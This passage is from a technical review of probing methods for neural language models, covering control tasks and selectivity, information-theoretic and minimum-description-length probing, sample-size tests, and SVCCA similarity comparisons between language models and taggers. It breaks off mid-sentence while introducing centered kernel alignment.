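The large hidden layer adds a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 21 points on the control labels. The probe with this layer has about 1.07 million parameters, compared with 46,000 for the linear probe. Nearly all of this extra capacity is unnecessary for tagging, since a probe that first reduces the hidden state to ten numbers does almost as well. The linear probe gets 71 percent of the control labels right, so even a simple probe can memorize a lot.

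Dropout did not improve the large probe's selectivity. When Hewitt and Liang switched off 40 percent of the units during training, the probe's accuracy on the control labels rose slightly, to 93.4 percent. The probes that Belinkov and colleagues trained on translation models had 500 hidden units and used dropout, so they probably had low selectivity as well. Smaller hidden layers, less training text and a penalty on large weights all raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real tags, but the penalty did so only at the right strength.

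Hewitt and Liang also found that the large probe often mistook words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plural proper nouns. The correct tag is singular because the word is part of a company name, and the linear probe seldom made this error. They suggest that the large probe found a plural ending and a proper name separately in the hidden state and combined them itself. If so, the error is better evidence about the probe than about ELMo.

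### Selectivity and the layers of ELMo

Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained LSTM that takes ELMo's layer 0 vectors as input. The table gives their results for linear probes, with the control accuracy calculated from the other two numbers.

| Representation | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
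|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on layer 0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second LSTM layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer tags words hardly more accurately than a probe on a network with random weights, but the control labels show that it can identify the current word much less easily. Hewitt and Liang conclude that it must rely more on properties that ELMo learned. They attribute the first layer's small lead in accuracy over the second to word identity, which a probe on the first layer can use more easily.

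The comparison with the untrained LSTM is convincing, but the one between ELMo's two layers is harder to interpret. The second layer's accuracy on the real tags is 0.6 points lower than the first layer's, and its selectivity is higher only because its control accuracy is 6 points lower. A layer could reach high selectivity just by losing information about the word's identity, without representing part of speech any better. High selectivity is a reason to think that the probe did not depend on memorizing words, but it doesn't show which layer represents the tags better.

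*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. The study replaced the usual probe with a prompt-based method, and its other experiments indicated that this method learned less of the task by itself than ordinary probes did. But the method scored 74.5 percent on the control labels for part of speech, 19.8 points below its score on the real tags, which would make it the least selective method in the study. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone accounts for learning random labels. A representation that identifies each word clearly makes the control task easier for any probe, so the control score depends on the representation too. Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison also shows this.

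Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks on other grounds. They argue that the task is quite unlike natural language because a control label never depends on context, so the ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for new words. They also question penalizing a probe for memorizing, since learning a language includes memorizing words. As for "Systems", they reply that stronger probes make fewer errors overall, so errors are a reason to choose a stronger probe.

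Control tasks of this kind suit labels that depend mostly on the word, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. Article labels present the same difficulty. The word "in" has a hundred different labels in the real task, one for each article, but would have only one in the control task. The control task would therefore be much easier than the real one, and selectivity would probably be negative. A better control for topic might sort 100 articles into five subjects of 20 articles each, and also into five random groups of 20. A probe that recognizes each article by its names could learn both groupings about equally well. If a probe learned the subjects much more easily, that would be evidence that the layer represents articles on the same subject in similar ways.

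### The information argument

Pimentel and colleagues went further and questioned whether probes should be simple at all. Their argument has four premises, in which $z$ is a word's tag, $h$ its hidden state and $s$ the sentence:

1. The amount that a hidden state encodes about the tag is their mutual information, $I(z;h)=H(z)-H(z\mid h)$.
2. A probe's average loss on new text, its cross-entropy, is never lower than $H(z\mid h)$, the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known, apart from chance variation in the sample.
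3. The model computes the hidden state from the sentence alone, so the hidden state can't contain more information about the tag than the sentence does: $I(z;h)\le I(z;s)$.
4. No two positions in any two sentences have exactly the same hidden state. In principle, one could therefore work out the sentence and the position from the hidden state.

The second premise follows from a standard identity. If the probe assigns probabilities $q(z\mid h)$ and the true probabilities are $p(z\mid h)$, then

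$$\underbrace{H_q(z\mid h)}_{\text{probe's loss}}=H(z\mid h)+\underbrace{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{probe's error}}$$

The KL term, which measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, is zero for a perfect probe and positive for any other. An imperfect probe's loss therefore overstates the remaining uncertainty, which makes the estimate of the information too low. A more accurate probe gives a better estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate one available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because the two are the same in terms of information.

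The third and fourth premises imply that if the hidden state determines the sentence, it contains exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, so no probe is needed to establish this. A perfect probe would measure how predictable tags are from English sentences and nothing about the model. For a left-to-right language model, the same reasoning applies to the words read so far. It also applies to an LSTM with random weights, whose hidden states will almost certainly differ for different inputs. Zhang and Bowman's results are consistent with this, since their untrained network came within a few points of the trained ones when the probe was large and had plenty of labelled data.

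Pimentel and colleagues estimated the information for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each language, they trained 50 networks of varying depth and size as probes and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word type one vector built partly from its letters, and with one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. The table gives the uncertainty about the tag in bits, without any representation and with each of the three.

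| Language | None | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

In English, BERT's hidden states leave 0.16 bits less uncertainty than fastText does, about 4 percent of the original uncertainty. This small difference is consistent with the high per-word baseline.

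The results for Finnish and Turkish can't be correct as estimates of information. By the fourth premise, BERT's hidden state identifies the word, so it must contain at least as much information about the tag as a fastText vector for that word. Yet in six of the eleven languages, BERT's estimate was no better than fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes could not extract everything from BERT with a finite amount of training text. Even their strongest probes therefore partly measured how easily a probe can learn the tags, which their definition of information excludes.

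### Ease of extraction

Most researchers who train probes want to know how easily the tags can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues concede that this is a reasonable aim, but suggest that future work should define it precisely. The information argument also shows why a precise definition is needed, since information in their sense can be useless to the network. Suppose the forget gate has reduced the signal marking a subject as plural to half a percent of its original value by the time the verb arrives. In exact arithmetic, that trace still distinguishes plural from singular perfectly, but the next layer multiplies it by ordinary weights and adds it to much larger numbers, so it has almost no effect.

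A language model's top-layer hidden state feeds into a softmax, which is a linear classifier over the vocabulary. A linear probe on that layer can therefore extract about as much as the model's own output step can, which is a good argument for using one there. The argument is weaker for lower layers, whose hidden states feed into another LSTM layer. As Saphra and Lopez note, nothing in training encourages a lower layer to make tags linearly separable.

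### Accuracy against complexity

In a follow-up, *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sufficient goal for a probe. Researchers who look only for the most accurate probe end up doing ordinary research on taggers. Those who insist on the simplest probe will prefer one-hot vectors, because a very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, which is all a one-hot vector contains. They would then have to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more about language than BERT does, which Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical.

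They propose training many probes on each representation and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. One representation is better than another at a given complexity if its frontier is higher there. The area under the frontier, up to a fixed maximum complexity, summarizes the curve in one number. For linear probes, they measured complexity by the size or rank of the weight matrix. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the tags among the words in the training text and measured how many the probe could memorize.

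For part of speech, fastText and one-hot vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of probe complexity, measured by the size of the weights. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was best for complex ones. The study attributes this to the task, because a plain dictionary lookup gets 86 percent of the universal tags right in English.

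When full dependency parsing replaced tagging, the representations ranked in the expected order. The area under the English frontier was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT was also ahead of fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly behind it in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). The curves are more informative than a single score, but the task still has to be hard enough to separate the representations.

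### Codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in one number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a text, but only Alice has the tags, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a tag that the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. A tag with probability one half takes 1 bit, and a tag with probability one eighth takes 3. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the total must also include the bits it takes for him to get it. Voita and Titov describe two ways to include them.

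The online code includes it indirectly. Suppose a text has 16 words and there are four possible tags:

1. Alice sends the tags of the first two words without a probe. With four equally likely tags, each costs 2 bits.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on those two words, starting from the same random weights. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to send the tags of words 3 and 4.
3. Both train a new probe on the first four words, and Alice uses it to send the next four tags.
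4. Both train a new probe on the first eight words, and Alice uses it to send the last eight tags.

The table shows how this might turn out for a trained and an untrained language model.

| Words sent | Words used to train the probe | Trained model, bits per word | Trained model, total | Untrained model, bits per word | Untrained model, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
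| 3–4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 6 |
| All | | | 10 | | 20 |

Sending all 16 tags without a probe would take 32 bits. The trained model brings this down to 10 and the untrained one to 20. Given much more text, the two probes might eventually reach the same accuracy, but the codelengths would still differ, because the probe on the untrained model needed more examples to get there. In general, if $K$ is the number of tags and the blocks end at words $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_S$, the codelength is

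$$L^{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ words. Voita and Titov ended their first block after 0.1 percent of the text and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

The variational code includes the cost of the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution $\beta$:

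$$L^{\text{var}}=\text{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2p_\theta(z_i\mid h_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the tags. If a weight can take almost any value without affecting the predictions, $\beta$ stays wide for that weight and describing it takes few bits, whereas a weight that must be exact takes more. Training minimizes the sum, so it removes units that take at least as many bits to describe as they save in encoding the tags.

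### Results that accuracy did not separate

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives accuracy in percent and the online codelength in thousands of bits, for about 950,000 words of training text.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control labels | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, control labels |
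|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random control labels than on the real tags, but the control labels took almost twice as many bits to encode. The accuracies correctly reflect how well each set of labels can be predicted without context, though Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong in this case. No probe can get every "report" right on the real tags without context, because the word can be a noun or a verb, whereas its control label never changes. The codelength reflects how hard the labels were to learn. The variational code gave similar results, and its training left probes of very different sizes. On the first LSTM layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two inner layers, while the one for the control labels kept 272 and 260.

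Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. In eight of ten probe settings, accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the control labels than for the real tags, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two LSTM layers also changed with the random starting point. The first layer scored higher with one starting point (97.48 to 97.31 percent) and the second with another (97.48 to 97.38), while the layers' codelengths remained clearly different.

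Codelength on the real tags is shorter for the first layer (96,000 bits) than for the second (115,000 bits), but selectivity is higher for the second. The measures rank the layers differently because selectivity falls when word identity is easy to extract, whereas codelength is affected only if word identity helps with tagging. Codelength is the better guide to how easily a probe can learn part of speech, so part of speech is easier to learn from the first layer. The second layer's higher selectivity indicates that a probe on it has less opportunity to get its score by memorizing words.

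On a larger collection of texts, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. For part of speech, the first LSTM layer scored 97.8 percent in the trained network and 95.7 percent in the random one. The online codelengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits, so the random network needed about 50 percent more. Layer 0 needed 462,000 bits, which means that even random recurrent layers supply useful context. On the second layer, the random network needed 36 percent more bits than the trained one under the online code, but only 8 percent more under the variational code. In a coreference task, where the probe decides whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational codelength was even slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one. The two codes usually rank representations in the same order, but small differences between codelengths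 need the same caution as small differences in accuracy.

A codelength also depends on the researcher's choices. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that the variational code depends on the distribution that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, which a researcher could choose to favour certain probes. The online code depends on the type of probe and on the order and amount of text. Codelengths are therefore comparable only between representations tested with the same probe on the same labels.

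### The amount of labelled text

A small training set makes differences between representations easier to see, as Zhang and Bowman found, but the size chosen can change which representation scores higher. In their experiments, the untrained network beat the autoencoder trained on 5 million sentences, 93.8 to 92.1 percent, when the probes had all the labelled text. It still led by a point with 10 percent of the text, but was more than six points behind with 1 percent. The online code avoids picking one size by adding up the probe's loss over many sizes. Plotting accuracy against the amount of training text would show the effect of size in more detail.

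Test sets should be large. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and proposed a way to choose the size. The researcher runs a small pilot study and measures the difference between two probes. A formula from learning theory then gives the amount of training text at which chance error should be less than half that difference.

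Their worked example of the formula miscounts the possible probes. They claim that with 65,536 training examples, a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers will almost certainly be within 3.9 points of the best possible accuracy. The calculation uses $2^{32}\times4{,}097$ possible probes, but a probe with 4,097 weights, each of which can take $2^{32}$ values, has $(2^{32})^{4097}$ possible settings. With that number, the formula allows an error of 167 points, which is no limit because accuracy can't be off by more than 100. The sizes they recommend worked well in their own tests, but this version of the formula can't justify them.

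Their method for checking a comparison is more useful. It applies McNemar's test, which counts only the test words on which the two probes differ. If one probe alone is right on $n_{10}$ words and the other alone on $n_{01}$, the test computes

$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_{01}-n_{10})^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The two layers of the German translation encoder, for example, differ by 25 words in 25,000. If one probe alone was right on 263 words and the other alone on 238, the formula gives $25^2/501$, or 1.25, which is far from significant. At the same rates, the researchers would need about 160,000 test words to have an 80 percent chance, the standard that Zhu and colleagues use, of detecting the difference. This estimate is optimistic, because errors within a sentence are not independent and a new random starting point for the probe can change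 the result by a tenth of a point.

### Controls on current models

Researchers still use these methods on much larger models, though often for properties other than part of speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used controls when probing two transformers, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state from the model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transferred to another run. Early hidden states did so more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control gave all hidden states at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did for words. Another shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position.

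The study scored its probes by how often they rank a successful hidden state above an unsuccessful one, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the layers it focused on, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within positions, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen. This second control is more informative because position alone can't explain the difference. An equivalent for part of speech would shuffle the tags among the occurrences of each word, so that "report" keeps its proportion of nouns and verbs but its tags no longer depend on context. The gap between real and shuffled tags would measure how much context contributes to the probe's score, which Hewitt and Liang's control does not isolate.

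*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built a control task like Hewitt and Liang's for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset for African languages, by giving each distinct word a random tag. Comparing selectivity between languages needs some care because, in a language with many word forms, more of the test words will be missing from the training text. No probe can learn the random tags of those words, so control accuracy will be lower and selectivity higher, even if the model represents part of speech no better.

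The choice of control may matter less than the early debate suggested. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed changing the representation instead of the labels, for example by replacing each hidden state with a vector that only identifies the word. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz argued that the two approaches are equivalent as long as the control is random, and their experiments supported this. Codelength also remains in use, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends selectivity as a check on accuracy, but it goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. A layer can also become more selective by retaining less information about word identity,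 as the comparison of ELMo's layers shows.

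## Comparing a layer with a separately trained tagger

Selectivity and codelength are meant to separate what a probe learned from what the language model learned. Saphra and Lopez instead compared the language model's hidden states with those of taggers they trained separately. They didn't use a probe, so the similarity score can't be inflated by one that memorizes words. But a correlation between two layers is harder to interpret than an accuracy, because it can be low when a layer holds the tags clearly and high when the layer doesn't hold them at all.

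### The networks and the text

The language model was a two-layer LSTM trained for 50 epochs, or full passes, on about 227 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) of Wikipedia text. Training adjusted the weights after every 1,400 tokens, or about 162,000 times per epoch. Whenever the loss on held-out text went up, Saphra and Lopez quartered the step size, which controls how far the weights move in one update. They ran the model over a test text at the end of every epoch.

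They compared these checkpoints with five single-layer LSTM taggers:

| Tagger | Training text | Labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | Wikipedia | 17 | Software |
| Fine part of speech | Groningen Meaning Bank | 36 | Human annotators |
| Coarse semantic tags | Groningen Meaning Bank | 14 | Software |
| Fine semantic tags | Groningen Meaning Bank | 67 | Software |
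| Topic | Wikipedia | 100 | Source article |

Saphra and Lopez compared the final version of each tagger with successive checkpoints of the language model. They compared the tagger's embedding layer with the language model's embedding layer, and the tagger's single recurrent layer with each of the language model's two recurrent layers. The main comparisons all used the same 191,000 tokens from the hundred long Wikipedia articles, even when the tagger had been trained on the Groningen Meaning Bank.

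### SVCCA in two steps

Cell 12 of one network doesn't correspond to any particular cell in another, because each network starts from random weights. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares directions, which are weighted sums of cells. It treats a layer as a matrix with one row per word and one column per cell. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices for two layers run on the same text, with each column's mean subtracted.

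**Step 1: drop the weak directions.** Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which a layer's hidden states vary most, and gives each a singular value $\sigma_i$, whose square is proportional to the variance in that direction. SVCCA keeps the smallest number of directions $k$ that covers 99 percent of the variance:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}\ge 0.99$$

It treats the rest as noise. This gives two narrower matrices, $A'$ and $B'$.

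**Step 2: match the directions that are left.** Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weights $w$ and $v$ that make $A'w$ and $B'v$ correlate as strongly as possible over the text:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,v}\frac{w^\top\Sigma_{AB}\,v}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_{AA}\,w}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_{BB}\,v}}$$

Here $\Sigma_{AB}$ contains the covariances between the columns of $A'$ and those of $B'$, and $\Sigma_{AA}$ and $\Sigma_{BB}$ contain the covariances within each matrix. CCA then finds the best pair of directions uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the narrower matrix has none left. The usual score is the average of the $r$ correlations:

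$$\text{SVCCA}(A,B)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$$

Saphra and Lopez use only the top pairs, up to a preset limit that they do not report. CCA finds the pairs in order of strength, so a lower limit gives a higher average. The scores in their study can therefore be compared with each other, but not necessarily with scores from other studies.

Raghu and colleagues use an example to explain why singular value decomposition should come before CCA. Suppose a layer with 50 directions matches 50 of the 200 directions in a second layer, and the other 150 are noise. CCA would give the same correlations if those 150 directions were useful. Singular value decomposition distinguishes the two cases because it drops the noise and keeps the useful directions. However, the average correlation is 1 in both cases, since it covers only as many pairs as the narrower layer has directions. Similarly, if a tagger's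 layer keeps fewer directions than the language model's, the score measures how much of the tagger's layer appears in the language model, which may hold much more.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each network has two cells, with these values at four words:

| | cats | house | live | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, cell 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Language model, cell 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
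| Tagger, cell 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Tagger, cell 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Each cell in the language model has a correlation of 0.5 with each cell in the tagger, so no two cells match. But adding the two cells gives (2, 2, −2, −2) in both networks, which is positive for the nouns and negative for the verbs, so these two directions have a correlation of 1. The other direction in each network is the difference between its cells, which is (2, −2, 2, −2) in the language model and (2, −2, −2, 2) in the tagger, and these have a correlation of 0. Both directions in each network have the same variance, so step 1 drops nothing, and the SVCCA score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

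Suppose the tagger's difference direction shrinks to a twentieth of its size. The cells become (1.05, 0.95, −1.05, −0.95) and (0.95, 1.05, −0.95, −1.05). The difference direction then accounts for only 0.25 percent of the tagger's variance, so step 1 drops it. Only the noun–verb direction is left, and the score rises to 1, even though neither network separates nouns from verbs any better than before.

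The score also depends on whether the 99 percent rule adds up the singular values or their squares. Raghu and colleagues write in their appendix that they add up the singular values. By that rule the small direction makes up 4.8 percent of the total, so it stays and the score remains 0.5. Using squares would remove that direction and give a score of 1 for the same hidden states.

### The ceiling and the floor

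Two real networks will not reach either end of the SVCCA scale. To find a realistic maximum, Saphra and Lopez trained a second language model with the same design on the same text, but from different random starting weights. Its similarity to the first model rose to about 0.64 during training. Saphra and Lopez did not expect any tagger to score higher.

This is a useful reference point but not a strict limit. As in the example, a layer that keeps only a few directions can score 1 if the other network has all of them. Two language models have to share many more directions, some of them weak. Training a second copy of each tagger from different starting weights would show how reproducible the tagger's layer is, which is a more relevant maximum for that tagger.

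To set a minimum for the similarity scores, Saphra and Lopez compared the language model with taggers trained on randomly shuffled labels. The similarity was still well above zero. They suggest that the structure of the input shapes a network's hidden states even when the labels are random. In her thesis, Saphra takes this as a sign that LSTMs preserve the structure of their input regardless of what they are trained to predict.

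Chance correlations are an unlikely explanation. For two unrelated layers, the expected average squared correlation is the number of directions in the wider layer divided by one less than the number of words. With 650 directions and 191,000 words, this is about 0.003, so the average correlation is below 0.06. The true figure will be somewhat higher because hidden states at neighbouring words are not independent. With only 1,000 words, however, two unrelated layers of this size would have an average squared correlation of about 0.65, and their SVCCA score would be at least as high as that of two trained language models.

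### Similarity during training

The main comparison used taggers that predict the next tag. On the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for coarse part of speech and consistently less similar to both semantic taggers. Similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took the longest to settle. On the first recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger fell early in training before it began to rise.

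The topic tagger's score was also consistently below that of the same tagger trained on shuffled topic labels. Saphra and Lopez infer that, early in training, the language model discards the context needed to identify a topic, and that it may retain more distant context later. But the topic tagger could also become less similar to the language model because of what the tagger discards, even if the language model represents topic well. A tagger trained on shuffled labels can only memorize which words happened to go with which labels, so its hidden states must identify recent words, as the language model's do. A tagger trained on real topics can discard whether the last word was "in" or "that", since neither helps identify the article. The shuffled-label score is therefore not strictly a lower bound.

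The language model's embeddings, by contrast, were very similar to those of all the taggers, but the similarity fell as training went on. Saphra and Lopez conclude that embeddings first pick up simple properties of words that help with any task and then specialize in language modelling.

The fall during training supports this, but the high starting level may have a less interesting cause. Embeddings ignore context, and a few hundred common words make up about half of English text. If the layers have 650 cells, a linear map can match the vectors of several hundred words exactly, whatever those vectors are. Two random embedding tables might therefore look quite similar on running text. Comparing the taggers with an untrained embedding table would show how much of the similarity comes from training.

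The fairest comparison is between part of speech and topic, because those two taggers were trained on the same articles. The semantic taggers were trained on a different corpus, which may have lowered their scores on Wikipedia. When Saphra and Lopez repeated the comparison on text from the Groningen Meaning Bank, similarities to the taggers trained on it were generally higher. The curves had much the same shapes, and Saphra and Lopez did not think the increase was large enough to change their conclusions.

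Taggers that predict the current tag gave a different ranking. Similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger dropped sharply on all layers, while the taggers trained on the Groningen Meaning Bank often scored slightly higher than before. Fine part of speech now had the highest similarity. In her thesis, Saphra describes this as a general effect of finer tags, although her example swaps the two part-of-speech taggers. The tagsets also differ in their training text and in who assigned the tags, so the number of tags may not be the reason. The claim that part of speech has the highest similarity holds for the coarse tags only when the tagger predicts the next tag.

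The earlier three-page paper shows only part of this. In it, Saphra and Lopez plot similarity for part of speech and topic, with scores rescaled so that the maximum is 1. If they rescaled each curve separately, a curve that peaks at 0.4 and one that peaks at 0.2 would reach the same height. Readers can therefore use the figure to judge when similarity rises and falls, but not how similar either tagger is to the language model.

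### The case against probes

Saphra and Lopez's feed-forward probe scores hardly changed during the language model's training, for either the current or the next tag, while the model's predictions improved and its hidden states moved much closer to their final form. Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns, and used only SVCCA for the rest of the study. They recommend that future work on linguistic structure do the same.

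They also report that their SVCCA experiments ran in hours instead of days, because they could use the same tagger for a given property at every checkpoint. SVCCA also requires running the language model only on the test text, whereas probing requires hidden states for the probes' training text too. Raghu and colleagues similarly favor SVCCA over methods that train an extra network for each comparison.

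Saving the hidden states would avoid some of this computation, although Saphra and Lopez write that the language model must run each time the probe does. The training, development and test text for the Wikipedia tags totals 953,000 tokens. Processing it once at each of the 50 checkpoints would take about 48 million tokens, less than a quarter of a single training epoch. Linear probes would also train faster than probes with a hidden layer. SVCCA would still be faster, but probably by less than the difference between hours and days.

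### Why flat probe scores may be correct

A flat curve is a problem only if the tags became easier to extract during the period the curve covers. The earliest checkpoint comes at the end of the first epoch, after the language model has processed 227 million tokens. If the model learned most of what it would learn about part of speech before then, a good probe should give a flat curve.

Probe accuracy also has little room to improve during training. Zhang and Bowman's probes scored only about three points higher on a trained language model than on an untrained LSTM. If the gain is similarly small here, most of it may come in the first epoch.

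The language model can also improve without getting any better at part of speech. If each word has only one possible tag, the loss on the next word splits into two parts:

$$-\log_2 P(x_{t+1})=-\log_2 P(y_{t+1})-\log_2 P(x_{t+1}\mid y_{t+1})$$

The first part is the loss from predicting the tag, and the second is the loss from choosing a word with that tag. Suppose the model's perplexity falls from 64 to 45, an improvement of about half a bit per word. All of that improvement could come from the second part. For example, the model might learn that "fish" is more likely than "wood" after "the cats ate", while its probability for a noun stays the same. Next-tag probes would then correctly show no change, even though the model's word predictions had improved.

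Saphra and Lopez's evidence shows that SVCCA is more sensitive to changes in the hidden states, but these can include changes that have nothing to do with tags. A better test of the probes would add checkpoints from the first epoch and an untrained network, and would use codelength or less labelled text to avoid scores that start near their maximum. If the curves were still flat after the first few thousand updates, the most likely explanation would be that the model learns part of speech very early.

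### Two counterexamples

Two artificial cases show how far similarity and probe accuracy can diverge. Both use a text with equal numbers of nouns and verbs, and layers whose directions are uncorrelated with each other.

In one case, the language model's layer has ten directions. Nine have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to part of speech. The tenth is +0.05 for every noun and −0.05 for every verb. A linear probe can tag every word correctly by giving this direction a large weight. The separately trained tagger has a single direction, which is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. The language model's tenth direction accounts for less than 0.03 percent of its layer's variance, so SVCCA drops it before comparing the layers. The remaining nine are unrelated to the tagger's direction, so the score is 0.

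In the other case, both layers have ten directions of equal variance. Nine are the same in both networks and encode facts about the input unrelated to the tag, such as the word's position in the sentence or the length of the previous sentence. The tenth encodes the tag in the tagger and something unrelated in the language model. Nine pairs correlate perfectly and one not at all, so the score is 0.9, but a probe for the tag on the language model performs at chance.

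| | Linear probe, percent correct | SVCCA score |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in one weak direction | 100 | 0 |
| Similar layers, no tag | 50 | 0.9 |

Similarity therefore doesn't show whether part of speech is present in a layer. Even when similarity is low, the language model might use the weak direction, because the next layer can give it a large weight just as a probe can.

Shuffled labels are a partial check on the second case. A tagger trained on them should also retain some general facts about the input, so its similarity to the language model indicates how much agreement to expect without tags. But the two taggers may retain different facts. Retaining the previous word helps both a language model and a tagger that predicts the next part of speech, but it does not help a tagger trained on shuffled labels. If the tagger trained on real labels is more similar to the language model than the shuffled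 one is, the reason may therefore be that both retain recent words, not that they share a representation of nouns and verbs.

Real layers are unlikely to be as extreme as these cases. Part of speech is useful for predicting the next word, so it probably accounts for more than a tiny share of the variance in a network trained on that task, and features of real text are seldom completely unrelated to tags. Because of these cases, though, one must show rather than assume that a change in similarity reflects a change in how the model represents tags.

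### Saphra's later comments

In her thesis, Saphra acknowledges that there is no theoretical reason why two modules of the same type in similar positions should have similar hidden states. She bases the assumption on several studies that found they usually do. She cites Wu and colleagues (2020), who found that RNNs and transformers trained on the same task had similar representations by SVCCA and related measures, and that models from the same family were more similar still. This supports comparing recurrent layers with each other, but it is weaker evidence for comparing a tagger with a language model, because the two are trained on different tasks.

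She also notes that nobody had yet shown whether a language model predicts words better when it is more similar to a tagger. Critics have found that a probe's accuracy often doesn't track the quality of the model, and without such a result, similarity may have the same flaw. Some encouraging evidence comes from networks that do the same task. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found that image networks that generalize to new pictures become more similar to each other than networks that memorize their training pictures.

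Her main objection to probes in the thesis, however, is that a probe's accuracy gives no interpretable account of how the hidden states are organized. This is a fair point, but an average correlation doesn't give one either. To get one, researchers would have to examine the matched directions, for instance by checking whether one separates nouns from verbs, as in the small example above.

### Criticism of correlation measures

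CCA gives the same score if a layer is rotated, stretched or otherwise transformed by an invertible linear map. Raghu and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the next layer can undo such a map by adjusting its weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object to this property in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the best-known criticism of CCA and SVCCA.

Any measure of this kind gives the same score to every layer that has at least as many cells as there are examples, as long as the examples are linearly independent. In that case, the measure can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. This doesn't affect Saphra and Lopez's results, because they used 191,000 tokens and only hundreds of cells.

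The other objection is that the size of a direction matters. Training by gradient descent depends on scale, and networks with different starting weights tend to share their largest directions. CCA counts all directions equally, so two networks that share only their largest directions get the same score as two that share only their smallest. SVCCA discards the very smallest directions but counts the rest equally.

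Kornblith and colleagues propose centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For two centered matrices, its linear version is

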